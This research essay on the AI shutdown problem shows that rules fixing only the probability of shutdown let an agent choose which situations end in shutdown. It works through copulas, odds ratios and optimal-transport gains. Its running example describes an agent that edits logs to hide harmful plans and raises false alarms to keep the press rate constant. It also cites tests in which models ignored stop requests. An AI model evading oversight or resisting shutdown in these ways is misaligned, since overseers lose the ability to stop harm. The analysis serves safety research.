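# Safety constraints on marginal probabilities and the agent's freedom to change dependence

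## What does a constraint on the probability of shutdown leave open?

An artificial agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The shutdown problem is how to build a useful agent that people can switch off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) posed this problem for agents with a shutdown button. They observed that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do more to achieve the goal while it is running. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets three requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, it should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The third matters because nobody will use an agent that is good only at shutting down.

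The second requirement is hard to make precise. An agent might prevent a button press by cutting a wire, but also by writing a reassuring report, making a promise or copying itself to another server. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained an agent to dislike "button manipulation" generally and strongly enough, partly because the concept seems so complex. Soares and colleagues similarly worry that if deception is penalized, an agent that still gains by misleading people will look for ways to do it that the definition of deception does not cover. A constraint on the probability of a press looks much easier to specify. If a press is exactly as likely as it would have been anyway, the agent seems to have neither prevented nor caused one.

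In Thornley's basic setting, the agent has three actions, which differ in how likely the agent believes a press of the shutdown button to be. Under Leave the probability is *g*, Prevent lowers it to some *f* < *g*, and Cause raises it to some *h* > *g*. Thornley describes Leave as the action that gives humans total control over the button, but in the mathematics the actions differ only in the probability of a press. Thornley also stipulates that the actions change nothing else, so whatever follows a press, or its absence, has the same probabilities under each. (He later relaxes this so that manipulation can use up the agent's resources.) The basic setting therefore doesn't cover an agent that changes which situations end in a press without changing how many do.

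Soares and colleagues use a similar device. Their example of a manipulative action is one in which the agent gives something up and lowers the probability of the shutdown button being pressed. They add that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to keep a new subagent correctable may lower the probability honestly, by reassuring its programmers, and many manipulative actions do not fit the description.

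### The same number of presses

To see what can go wrong, suppose an agent runs a company's servers overnight, and consider 100 equally likely nights. On 10 of them, the agent's plan would do serious harm, such as wiping records that nobody can restore. On the other 90, the plan is harmless. Overseers watch the logs and may press the shutdown button.

The comparison needs a baseline, which is what would happen if the agent took a specified default action, here leaving the logs and the overseers alone. The agent could instead edit the logs on the harmful nights so that nothing looks wrong, and set off a false alarm on eight quiet nights, when it has little to do anyway.

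| | Harmful nights | Harmless nights | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: press | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Baseline: no press | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| After the agent acts: press | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After the agent acts: no press | 10 | 80 | 90 |

The right-hand column shows the marginal probabilities of a press and of no press. A marginal probability is the probability of one event, averaged over everything else that may happen. The marginal probabilities of a press and of a harmful night are each 0.10, both before and after.

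The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of events, shown in the four inner cells of each half of the table. The joint probability of harm and a press falls from 0.08 to zero. The conditional probability of a press, meaning its probability given another event, falls from 0.8 to zero on a harmful night and rises from about 0.02 to about 0.11 on a harmless one.

Besides the marginals, the joint distribution contains the dependence between outcomes, meaning which ones tend to occur together. If presses had nothing to do with harm, the two marginals would multiply, and a press would coincide with a harmful plan on one night in a hundred (0.10 × 0.10). At baseline, the two coincide on eight nights in a hundred. After the agent acts, they never do. The button is then worse than one pressed at random on a tenth of all nights, which would stop an average of one harmful plan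 per hundred nights.

A night whose shutdown outcome differs from the baseline is a switch. There are sixteen switches here, eight in each direction. Together they make up a reassignment, meaning that the agent has changed which situations end in shutdown without changing the overall probability of shutdown. (This agent does shut down when someone presses, so a press and a shutdown are equivalent here.) "Leave the probability of shutdown unchanged" is a marginal constraint because it restricts only marginal probabilities, and the agent has fully obeyed it. A joint constraint would also restrict which outcomes occur together. With these marginals, the number of harmful nights that end in a press could be anywhere from zero to ten (the Fréchet bounds), and the agent has brought it down to zero.

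The rule stops the agent from disabling the button, since that would reduce the probability of a press to zero. But once the agent has hidden eight harmful plans, the probability of a press stands at 0.02, and the agent can comply only by undoing what it did or by causing eight false-alarm presses elsewhere. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for agents that change the world as little as possible, describes a related effect called the offsetting problem. An agent whose impact is measured against a world where it never acted has a reason to reverse the effects of its earlier actions, whatever harm the reversal does.

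### Why it matters which situations end in shutdown

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a blog post by John Wentworth, describes an agent that causes some button presses and prevents others in proportions that leave the probability of a press unchanged. The agent does this as part of trammelling, a process in which an agent that leaves some options unranked comes to act as if it ranked them all. Wentworth would like an agent not to cause such switches even when the relative frequencies stay the same. One commenter asked why this matters if the probability of a press does not change, and whether the worry was that people's ability to influence the button might be diminishing. Another commenter agreed that it was, because the button is meant to let people choose whether to press it, and it is bad for the agent to cause presses they don't want or prevent presses they do. That the agent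 trades equal probability in both directions, this commenter added, "doesn't make it any less bad from our perspective".

In the server example, let *L* be the overseers' loss from each unstopped harmful plan and *c* their loss from each needless shutdown. Over the hundred nights, they lose 2*L* + 2*c* at baseline and 10*L* + 10*c* after the agent acts, an increase of 8*L* + 8*c*. The marginal constraint does not rule out this increase, because there are eight fewer needed shutdowns and eight more needless ones, which leaves the total number of shutdowns unchanged.

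This assumes that the overseers' judgement is worth something. At baseline they miss two harmful plans and press the button twice needlessly, and an agent that moved those two presses to the nights they missed would help them. But the agent would be relying on its own view of what counts as harm, and the button exists for the case where that view may be wrong. Soares and colleagues assume from the start that the goal the programmers have written down is potentially flawed and that nobody should trust it.

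Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates Thornley's requirements so that they apply in specified circumstances. In those circumstances, the agent should shut down on request and should not try to prevent requests. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A probability averaged over all circumstances cannot express such a requirement. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a request. This puts in doubt whether an unchanged probability is the right target.

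Tests of current models show that an average can conceal large differences, and that a count of stops is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent stopped for. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work and noted whether seven models stopped. On sessions from real software developers, the models failed to comply 1.4% of the time overall, but Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop. In a further experiment, the researchers planted fake requests in files that the agents read, and the models could not check where a request came from. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro disobeyed 4.0% of genuine requests and stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones, while Fable 5 disobeyed 23.0% of genuine requests and stopped for one of 32 fake ones. These figures measure obedience to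 requests, not the pressing of a button, and they give no evidence that a model was balancing one kind of case against another.

### Who has proposed rules of this kind

No published work seems to defend the bare rule that the probability of the shutdown button being pressed must not change, and that this is sufficient. Several related rules exist, and they differ in how much they leave open.

The oldest of them belong to work on low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want a powerful AI to leave the world roughly as it would have been had nobody turned the AI on. They suggest describing the world by a very long list of variables, millions if not billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI then pays a penalty for the largest shift in probability:

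*R* = max |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*)|

*X* is the event that the AI comes on, ¬*X* is the event that it does not, and the maximum is taken over all the values that *V* can take. Because *V* is the whole list of values, the formula constrains the joint distribution of everything on the list, not just the distribution of each variable. The AI is therefore free to change a dependence only if it involves something not on the list.

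In the server example, the penalty depends on what is on the list. The baseline here has to be the default action, since an agent that was never turned on can't be shut down. If the list contains only "press", the penalty for the reassignment is zero. If it also contains "harmful night", each of the four cells changes by eight nights in a hundred, so the penalty is 0.08. Naiff and Goel restate another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures in terms of events. Their version requires every event in a chosen set to have about the same probability whether the agent acts or does nothing. Whether this rule is marginal or joint depends on the set. If the set contains "press" and "harmful night" but not the combination of the two, the agent on the servers satisfies the rule.

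In a more recent, related approach, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, where the length depends on when shutdown comes. The hope is that these agents will satisfy Neutrality, which *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a post on the experimental side of the project, defines as never giving anything up to shift probability between different lengths. The probability of shutdown can still change under this condition, as long as the agent gives up nothing to change it.

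The way experimenters score it is another matter. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to choose at random between run lengths, and the Neutrality score, as Thorstad sets it out, is the entropy of the run lengths:

−Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

With two possible lengths, the Neutrality score reaches its maximum of 1 when each has probability one half. The score depends only on these marginal probabilities. Two agents that each stop early half the time get the same score, even if one stops early when its plans are harmful and the other when they are harmless. A second score, Usefulness, measures how many coins the agent collects compared with the best possible for each length. Neither score involves overseers. This is not a flaw in a small grid world built to test random choice, but a high Neutrality score gives no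 evidence about which situations end in shutdown.

The closest published precedent for this worry comes from research on agents that learn their goal as they act. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change, in expectation, the reward function it ends up with. They show that this guarantees little with an example in which a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded for a black win if it plays white and for a white win if it plays black. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then plays to lose.

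They also ran an experiment in which the agent didn't need to be so cunning. A simulated child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the choice of whom to ask does not affect the probability of either career. The researchers stipulate that the mother's answer is the right one. The agent learns to ask the father because he is closer. It expects a reward of 5.2 but gets only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, while an agent that treats her answer as correct gets 5.0. Both cases concern which goal an agent adopts, not whether it keeps running, but the same structure applies to shutdown. An agent can break the link between outcomes and the situations that call for them merely because doing so takes fewer steps.

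A constraint on the probability of shutdown leaves three questions open. How much can an agent change the dependence between events once a rule has fixed their marginal probabilities? When would it do so, given that tidying logs and raising false alarms take effort? And what further constraint, on joint probabilities or on what the agent causes, would remove this freedom and still leave the agent useful?

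## How much freedom remains once the marginals are fixed?

A coupling of a set of marginals is any joint distribution that has those marginals. A constraint that fixes only the marginals permits every coupling. The set of couplings is an upper limit on the agent's freedom, because a real agent may be unable to produce some of them.

### Two events

Let *s* be the probability of shutdown, *h* the probability that the agent's plan is harmful, and *j* the joint probability of both. The other three combinations follow by subtraction. Shutdown without harm has probability *s* − *j*, harm without shutdown has probability *h* − *j*, and neither has probability 1 − *s* − *h* + *j*. None of these can be negative, so *j* cannot exceed *s* or *h*, and it cannot fall below zero or below *s* + *h* − 1:

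max(0, *s* + *h* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*s*, *h*)

These are the Fréchet bounds. Every value from the lower bound to the upper gives four valid probabilities with the right marginals. With *s* = *h* = 0.1, as in the server example, *j* can be anything from 0 to 0.1, and independence would make it 0.01.

Independence is therefore close to the bottom of the range. But people press a shutdown button for a reason, so a realistic baseline is well above independence, and most of the range lies below that baseline. Erdely (2024), in *A subcopula characterization of dependence for the Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution*, measures dependence by dividing the distance from independence by the largest distance possible in the same direction. In the earlier server example, where eight of ten harmful nights ended in a press, this measure starts at 0.78 (0.07 divided by 0.09). The agent's reassignment lowers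 it to −1, the minimum.

A marginal constraint guarantees only the lower bound, which is usually zero because it is positive only when *s* + *h* is greater than 1. To guarantee from the marginals alone that at least half of all harmful plans end in shutdown, the agent has to be shut down at least 95% of the time if one plan in ten is harmful, and at least 99.5% of the time if one in a hundred is, and nobody would want an agent that is shut down so often. For a fixed shutdown rate, the guarantee also gets weaker as harm gets rarer, and the harms that worry people most are rare.

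The upper bound limits the overseers too. If shutdown happens in 2% of situations and harm in 10%, at most one harmful plan in five can end in shutdown, however well the overseers choose. Shutdown and harm can coincide perfectly only if they are equally likely.

### More events, more freedom

A table with two rows and two columns has four cells, which must add up to 1, so three numbers describe it. The two marginals fix two of these and leave one free, which is *j*. Describing a table with *m* rows and *n* columns takes *mn* − 1 numbers. The row totals fix *m* − 1 of them and the column totals *n* − 1, which leaves (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) free. Suppose a rule distinguishes 25 shutdown outcomes, one for each of 24 hours and one for no shutdown, and harm comes in five grades. The marginals then fix 28 numbers and leave 96 free.

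The count grows much faster with the number of events. For *k* events that each happen or don't, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, and so 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 numbers to choose. The marginals fix *k* of them, one for each event:

free numbers = 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 − *k*

That makes 1 for two events, 4 for three and 1,013 for ten. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) derives the same count differently, by writing every such distribution as a polynomial in which the marginals determine only the constant and the *k* simplest coefficients. Each new event adds one marginal that a rule could fix and roughly doubles the number of quantities left free.

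Fixed marginals still allow extreme joint distributions, which a count of free numbers doesn't show. Fontana and Semeraro (2022), in *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions*, study the case where all the events have the same probability. The possible joint distributions then form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, and each distribution is a weighted average of the corners. When each event has probability 2/5, there are 9 corners for three events, 5,162 for five and 1,251,069 for six. Six events can occur in 64 combinations, and a corner puts all of the probability on at most seven of them. An agent could in principle rule out the other 57 and still leave each event as likely as before.

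Fixing the joint probability of every pair of events as well would remove only 45 of the 1,013 free numbers, one for each pair of the ten events, and leave 968. We can add a third event to the server example to show what this freedom can mean in practice: on 10 of the 100 nights, the backups are offline. A harmful plan is much worse on such a night, because nobody can restore what it destroys. Here are two ways the hundred nights might turn out.

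| Press? | Harmful plan? | Backups offline? | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 | 8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 8 | 6 |
| No | No | No | 80 | 82 |

Both arrangements have ten presses, ten harmful nights and ten nights without backups. In both, a press coincides with a harmful plan on eight nights, a press with missing backups on two, and a harmful plan with missing backups on two. But the overseers stop both plans that would do permanent damage in the first arrangement and neither in the second. An agent that moved from the first to the second would still satisfy a rule that fixes how often each event and each pair of events occurs.

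Erdely works out how much the joint probability of three events can vary when they are equally likely and pairwise independent. If each has probability 0.1, the probability that all three occur can be anywhere from 0 to 0.01, whereas full independence would make it 0.001. If each has probability one half, any two can completely determine the third, although checking the events two at a time would show no dependence.

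Constraints on pairs remove some freedom, though. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) considers the probability that at least one of several events happens. If one event has probability 1/2 and the probabilities of the others add up to 1/2, the marginals alone allow this probability to reach 1, while pairwise independence limits it to 3/4. How much a constraint on pairs helps depends on whether the harm comes from two things going wrong together or from three.

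### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

The events discussed so far either happen or do not, but many quantities that matter to overseers vary continuously, such as the time of shutdown or the size of a loss. A single function, called the copula, describes the dependence between two such quantities, which no finite list of numbers can do.

The shutdown time *X* has distribution function *F*(*x*), the probability that shutdown comes at or before time *x*. The loss *Y* from the agent's plan has distribution function *G*(*y*), the probability that the loss is at most *y*.

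The next step is to replace each value with its rank, *U* = *F*(*X*) and *V* = *G*(*Y*). A night whose loss is greater than on 70% of nights gets a loss rank of 0.7. If the quantities are continuous, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distributions looked like: a tenth of nights always have a rank below 0.1, and half have a rank below 0.5. The ranks thus carry no information about the marginals. What remains is which ranks occur together, and the copula records this as a joint probability:

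*C*(*u*, *v*) = P(*U* ≤ *u* and *V* ≤ *v*)

To get the original joint distribution back, one puts the marginals into the copula:

P(*X* ≤ *x* and *Y* ≤ *y*) = *C*(*F*(*x*), *G*(*y*))

Sklar's theorem (1959) guarantees that every joint distribution has a copula for which this equation holds, and that the copula is unique if both quantities are continuous. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution with those marginals. The converse matters more for safety rules because it means that a rule that fixes *F* and *G* leaves every copula available.

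Every copula lies between max(0, *u* + *v* − 1) and min(*u*, *v*), which are the Fréchet bounds in a more general form. Under the upper bound, both quantities always have the same rank, so the agent runs longest on the nights when its plan costs most. Under the lower bound, the ranks are exact opposites, and the agent runs longest when its plan costs least. The product copula, *uv*, lies between them and describes independence. The overseers would much prefer opposite ranks to equal ranks, but both give the same distribution of shutdown times, so a rule on that distribution applies equally to both.

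A copula also stays the same if we measure the loss on another scale, such as logarithms of dollars, because the ranks don't change. It therefore seems ideal for a rule to protect. A rule could tell the agent to leave both the marginals and the copula unchanged, which would fix the whole joint distribution.

This works only for continuous quantities. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, went back to the original French paper and found that the theorem as textbooks state it isn't there. Sklar first described a function, later named the subcopula, that is always unique but is defined only at the values *F* and *G* take. He then stated that one can extend it to a full copula, in general in more than one way. For continuous quantities, *F* and *G* take every value between 0 and 1, so there is nothing to extend. In Geenens's view, dependence separates cleanly from the marginals only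 in this case, and the usual statement of the theorem obscures this.

### Why yes-or-no events cause trouble

If we code shutdown and harm as 1 when they happen and 0 when they don't, the distribution function for shutdown takes only the values 0, 1 − *s* and 1, and the one for harm takes only 0, 1 − *h* and 1. All copulas agree along the edges of the unit square, so the table of probabilities determines the copula at only one interior point, (1 − *s*, 1 − *h*), where its value is the probability of neither shutdown nor harm. Any copula with that value at that point reproduces the table, even if it differs elsewhere.

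*A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (Genest and Neslehova, 2007) gives an example with two independent events, each with probability one half. The product copula gives the correct joint probabilities, but so does an equal mixture of the two extreme copulas, in which the ranks are always either equal or exactly opposite. A copula with very strong dependence can therefore correctly describe independent events.

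They also used Kendall's tau to measure how far apart the fitting copulas can be. Tau is the probability that two cases drawn at random are in the same order on both quantities, minus the probability that they are in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. For two yes-or-no events, the tau values of the copulas that fit a given table always span at least 1, half of the scale. If shutdown and harm are independent and each has probability 0.1, tau ranges from −0.97 to 0.97.

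The fact that several copulas fit the baseline doesn't matter for a safety rule while both marginals stay fixed. Those copulas all agree on the table, so "keep the copula fixed" just means "keep *j* fixed". It does matter when a marginal changes for legitimate reasons. Suppose the agent takes on riskier work, so that 20 nights in a hundred are harmful instead of 10, and the overseers respond by pressing the button on 20 nights. The rule now depends on the copula's value at (0.8, 0.8), which the baseline doesn't determine. Some copulas that fit the baseline have the overseers stopping all 20 harmful plans, while others have them stopping only eight. "Keep the copula fixed" is therefore not yet a well-defined rule, and an agent could comply with whichever reading suited it.

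*A Review of Multivariate Distributions for Count Data* (2016) cites several statisticians who think that the lack of uniqueness has no major practical consequences. Genest and Neslehova themselves defend copulas as a valid way to build models of counts and recommend them for simulations. A statistician who fits a model first chooses a family of copulas, which settles what the data leave undetermined, and the data are not chosen to make that family a bad choice. A rule for an agent requires the same choice, and the agent will make it if the rule's author does not.

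Familiar measures of association are not a safe substitute. Genest and Neslehova show that Kendall's tau depends on the marginals when it is computed directly from yes-or-no events. For example, two events that each have probability 0.1 and always happen together have a tau of only 0.18.

### The odds ratio as a substitute

The usual remedy is the odds ratio:

*ω* = (P(both) × P(neither)) / (P(shutdown only) × P(harm only))

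In the server example, the baseline odds ratio is (8 × 88) / (2 × 2) = 176, since the odds of a press are 4 to 1 on a harmful night and 1 to 44 on a harmless one. Independence would give an odds ratio of 1, and the agent's reassignment reduces it to zero.

For such events, the odds ratio has the property that the copula loses. Suppose harmful nights become twice as common relative to harmless ones, while the overseers react to each kind of night as before. One row of the table then doubles relative to the other, and the factor of two cancels out of the odds ratio. *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (Geenens, 2019) defines dependence by this invariance. Two tables have the same dependence if multiplying the rows and columns of one by positive numbers, then rescaling the total to 1, produces the other. The idea goes back to the statistician Udny Yule, who in 1912 compared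 vaccination and recovery among smallpox patients at three hospitals. The proportions of vaccinated patients and of survivors differed so much between hospitals that the raw tables were hard to compare. Once Yule evened out the margins, the association was positive and similarly strong in all three.

The two marginals and an odds ratio determine the whole table, which can be found by solving a quadratic equation. Keeping the odds ratio fixed therefore gives a definite new table when the marginals change. For the riskier work, with 20 harmful nights and 20 presses, this rule implies that the overseers should stop about 17 of the 20 harmful plans, though other conventions give different numbers.

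| What stays fixed when harm and presses both double | Harmful plans stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Some copula that fits the baseline | 8 to 20 |
| The copula that spreads probability evenly within each cell | 9.5 |
| Erdely's measure, at 0.78 | 16.4 |
| The odds ratio, at 176 | 17.2 |

Statisticians use the convention in the second row most readily, because it amounts to adding random noise to the data until they look continuous. Geenens calls it just one choice among all the copulas that fit, and not always the most natural one. Here it would allow the agent to stop fewer than half of the harmful plans, compared with 80% at baseline. Because the noise doesn't distinguish between harmless nights, the overseers get almost no credit for recognising the new dangers. The odds ratio and Erdely's measure nearly agree in this example, but they are not guaranteed to agree elsewhere.

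Larger tables need more than one odds ratio. *Identifying treatment effects on categorical outcomes in IV models* (2025) follows Geenens in describing the dependence in a table by a grid of (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) odds ratios, which matches the count of free numbers above. *The empirical discrete copula process* (2025) extends the approach to more than two variables. Odds ratios would make a rule protecting all the dependence among ten events well defined, but the rule would still have to specify 1,013 numbers.

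The odds ratio also handles zeros poorly. If the overseers never press needlessly, it is infinite whether they stop every harmful plan or one in ten. Geenens argues that this is correct, because if presses are rare and all of them fall on harmful nights, the dependence is as strong as the marginals allow, and the shortage of presses is a fact about the marginals. That is reasonable statistically, but it means an odds ratio protects the overseers only when combined with a constraint on the marginals.

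### When the harm has a size

Treating harm as a yes-or-no matter ignores its severity. Suppose instead that *X* is the loss that would follow if the agent's plan went ahead, and that *X* has probability density *f*. Shutdown is still a single event with probability *s*. If both marginals are fixed, what distributions can *X* have conditional on shutdown?

Let *g* be the density of *X* given shutdown and *k* its density given that the agent keeps running. The overall density is the weighted average of the two:

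*f*(*x*) = *s* *g*(*x*) + (1 − *s*) *k*(*x*)

The second term cannot be negative, so *s* *g*(*x*) can be at most *f*(*x*), and therefore

*g*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*) / *s*

Every density that obeys this inequality is possible. The agent can achieve a given *g* if it is shut down with probability *s* *g*(*x*) / *f*(*x*) whenever the loss would be *x*. The inequality ensures that this probability is never more than 1. Its average over all losses is *s*, as required, and the losses when shutdown occurs have density *g*. A marginal constraint therefore allows exactly those distributions whose density is nowhere more than 1/*s* times the overall density.

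The Fréchet upper bound is a special case of this inequality. For any range of losses with total probability *h*, the inequality limits the probability of that range given shutdown to at most *h*/*s*. Equivalently, the joint probability of shutdown and a loss in that range is at most *h*. With two yes-or-no events, only one number remained free, but now the agent can choose a value at every size of loss, so a function remains free.

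The same set of distributions appears in work on cautious decision-making. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) both use the conditional value at risk, which for a continuous quantity is its average over the worst fraction *α* of cases. Both give an equivalent definition as the lowest average an adversary could produce by raising the density of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/*α*. An agent that chooses which situations end in shutdown faces the same limit, with *s* in place of *α*. Its extreme choices are to put all the shutdowns where the loss would be greatest or where it would be smallest.

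The rarer shutdowns are, the more heavily they can be concentrated on particular losses. When the probability of shutdown, *s*, is 0.1, some losses can be up to 10 times as common among situations that end in shutdown as they are overall. At *s* = 0.01, they can be up to 100 times as common. If the loss is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the average loss that a shutdown prevents can be anything from 5 to 95 at *s* = 0.1, and anything from 0.5 to 99.5 at *s* = 0.01.

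Rarer shutdowns can leave less at stake, because there are fewer of them to misplace. In the same example, shutdowns in a tenth of situations prevent between 1% and 19% of the total expected loss, depending on where they occur. Shutdowns in a hundredth prevent at most 2%, so moving them around makes little difference to the total. Moving them would matter much more if most of the expected loss came from a few disasters. If the worst 1% of situations accounted for 90% of the expected loss, the same 1% probability of shutdown could prevent 90% of the loss or almost none, depending on the shutdowns' placement.

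## When does an agent gain by changing the dependence?

An agent that may choose among many couplings still needs a reason to leave the baseline. If it maximises expected utility, it will pick the coupling with the highest average utility among those with the required marginals. This is an optimal transport problem. Economists use the same mathematics to work out which workers should go to which firms, and much of what they know about matching carries over to shutdown.

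### The agent's choice as a transport problem

Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, set the problem up with two lists of types, such as kinds of worker and kinds of job. A plan μ gives the number of workers of type *x* who take jobs of type *y*, and each such match produces a surplus Φ(*x*, *y*). The planner chooses μ to maximise

Σ μ(*x*, *y*) Φ(*x*, *y*)

while placing every worker and filling every job. These two requirements fix the row and column totals of μ, which are its marginals.

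For shutdown, the workers become situations and the jobs become two outcomes, shutting down and continuing. The surplus is the agent's utility, and the totals are the probability of each situation, the probability of shutdown *s*, and 1 − *s*. The agent must choose a single policy that sets a probability of shutdown for every situation, so that the average is *s*. If the rule applied separately each night, after the agent had seen what kind of night it was, the agent couldn't offset a lower probability of shutdown on one kind of night with a higher one on another.

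Exchanging the outcomes of a situation that ends in shutdown and one that doesn't leaves the totals unchanged. The exchange improves the plan for the agent if it would lose more from shutdown in the first situation than in the second. In the server example, suppose the harmful plan is worth 10 to the agent because wiping records frees disk space quickly, the plan for a quiet night is worth 2, and shutdown is worth 0. Each exchange then gains the agent 8, and the eight exchanges gain it 64 over the hundred nights. They require sixteen switches, so the agent benefits overall if editing logs and raising false alarms reduces that gain by less than 4 per switch.

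A plan is optimal when no exchange of outcomes improves it, whether between two situations or around a longer cycle of them. This condition is called cyclical monotonicity. With only two outcomes, any longer cycle breaks up into exchanges between pairs, so checking pairs is enough.

In many problems we can predict the best plan without knowing the utilities exactly. A utility function is supermodular if having more of one thing makes more of the other worth at least as much as before. For *x*′ > *x* and *y*′ > *y*, this means

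*u*(*x*′, *y*′) + *u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*) + *u*(*x*, *y*′)

The left side of the inequality pairs high with high and low with low, while the right side mixes them. The economist Gary Becker used this property in 1973 to explain who matches with whom. *Matching Multidimensional Types* (2020) restates his results. Pairing high with high is optimal when output is supermodular, and it is the only optimum when the inequality is strict. When the inequality is reversed, output is submodular and high should be paired with low. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) gives the general result that the coupling in which all ranks are equal, the Fréchet upper bound, maximises the expectation of every supermodular function.

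Continuing and having a valuable plan are complements in this sense, because continuing is worth more when the plan is worth more. The agent will therefore want to continue when its plans are worth most and have its shutdowns happen when its plans are worth least, even if it doesn't know or care which plans are harmful.

### How much the agent gains

Let the agent's utility be 0 if it shuts down and *U* if it continues, where *U* varies between situations. (The letter stood for a rank in the discussion of copulas.) No published work seems to state the gain from reassignment as a formula, but a short calculation gives it. Shutdown deprives the agent of *U* wherever it happens, so under any coupling

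expected utility = E[*U*] − *s* × E[*U* | shutdown]

The marginals fix E[*U*] and *s*, so the agent can change only the last term, the average value of the plans that shutdown interrupts. If shutdowns happen at random, that average is E[*U*]. It is lowest when all the shutdowns fall in the worst fraction *s* of situations, because the density of any value given shutdown is at most 1/*s* times its overall density. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) uses the same general principle in a proof about telling experts from quacks: a weighted sum with a fixed total and a cap at each point is largest when the points with the highest weights are filled first.

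Write *L* for the mean of *U* over its lowest fraction *s*. Compared with random shutdowns, the agent gains

gain = *s* × (E[*U*] − *L*)

Suppose *U* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and *s* = 0.1. With random shutdowns, the agent expects 0.9 × 50 = 45. If it shuts down only when *U* is below 10, the interrupted plans are worth 5 on average, and it expects 50 − 0.1 × 5 = 49.5. An agent that never shut down would expect 50. Random shutdowns reduce this by 5, and reassigning the shutdowns to low values of *U* recovers 4.5 of that, or 90%, without changing the probability of shutdown.

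| Value of continuing | Probability of shutdown | Random shutdowns | Best placement | Share of the cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 49.995 | 99% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.1 | 45 | 49.5 | 90% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 50% |
| 45 to 55 | 0.1 | 45 | 45.45 | 9% |
| Always 50 | 0.1 | 45 | 45 | 0% |

The agent can easily place rare shutdowns in situations where it has almost nothing to lose, so it avoids nearly all of the loss they would cause, although that loss was small to begin with. In the last three rows, *U* always averages 50, but its range and *s* differ. At *s* = 0.1, narrowing the range to a tenth of its width reduces the gain from 4.5 to 0.45. The agent's incentive to change the dependence therefore comes from variation in how much it would lose by being shut down. A large loss that never varies gives it a strong reason to avoid shutdown altogether but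 no reason to change which situations shutdowns occur in.

The most any coupling can give is 49.5. In every situation, the agent's utility is at most max(0, *U* − 10), plus 10 if it continues. The first term averages 40.5 over all situations, and the second averages 9 because the agent continues nine times in ten. These averages add up to 49.5, whichever situations end in shutdown.

Values like this one come from the dual of the transport problem, and Fahli and Galichon interpret them as the shadow values of the marginal constraints, meaning what a slight relaxation would be worth. Once the agent has reassigned its shutdowns, cutting their probability by one percentage point would gain it only 0.1 (a hundredth of 10), compared with 0.5 if its shutdowns fell at random. The freedom to reassign therefore gives the agent less incentive to break the rule. This helps the overseers somewhat, but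 it also means that an agent may readily obey a marginal constraint because it loses so little by doing so.

Overseers don't press the button at random, of course. For any other baseline, the gain is

gain = *s* × (E[*U* | shutdown at baseline] − *L*)

The agent gains more by reassigning shutdowns when the overseers are better at stopping the plans it values most. In the extreme case, where they stop the top tenth, the agent expects 40.5 at baseline and can gain 9 by reassigning, twice as much as with random shutdowns. If they stop the bottom tenth, it can gain nothing.

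### Knowledge, influence and cost

The calculation so far assumes that the agent knows *U* in every situation and can decide which situations end in shutdown, without giving anything up. Any of these assumptions can fail, which shrinks the gain.

An agent that sees only a signal *Z*, such as a forecast of the night's workload, can make shutdown depend only on *Z* and on chance. In the formula, *U* is then replaced by its expected value given the signal, E[*U* | *Z*]. This has the same mean as *U* but usually varies less, so the gain can't be larger. If the signal shows only whether *U* is above or below 50, the expected values are 75 and 25. The agent puts all its shutdowns in the lower half and gains 0.1 × (50 − 25) = 2.5, more than half of the full gain of 4.5. If the signal instead equals *U* with probability *q* and is otherwise an unrelated draw from the same distribution, the gain is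 4.5*q*. Better prediction therefore raises the gain even if the agent's goals stay the same, so a test on an agent that predicts poorly is weak evidence about its successor.

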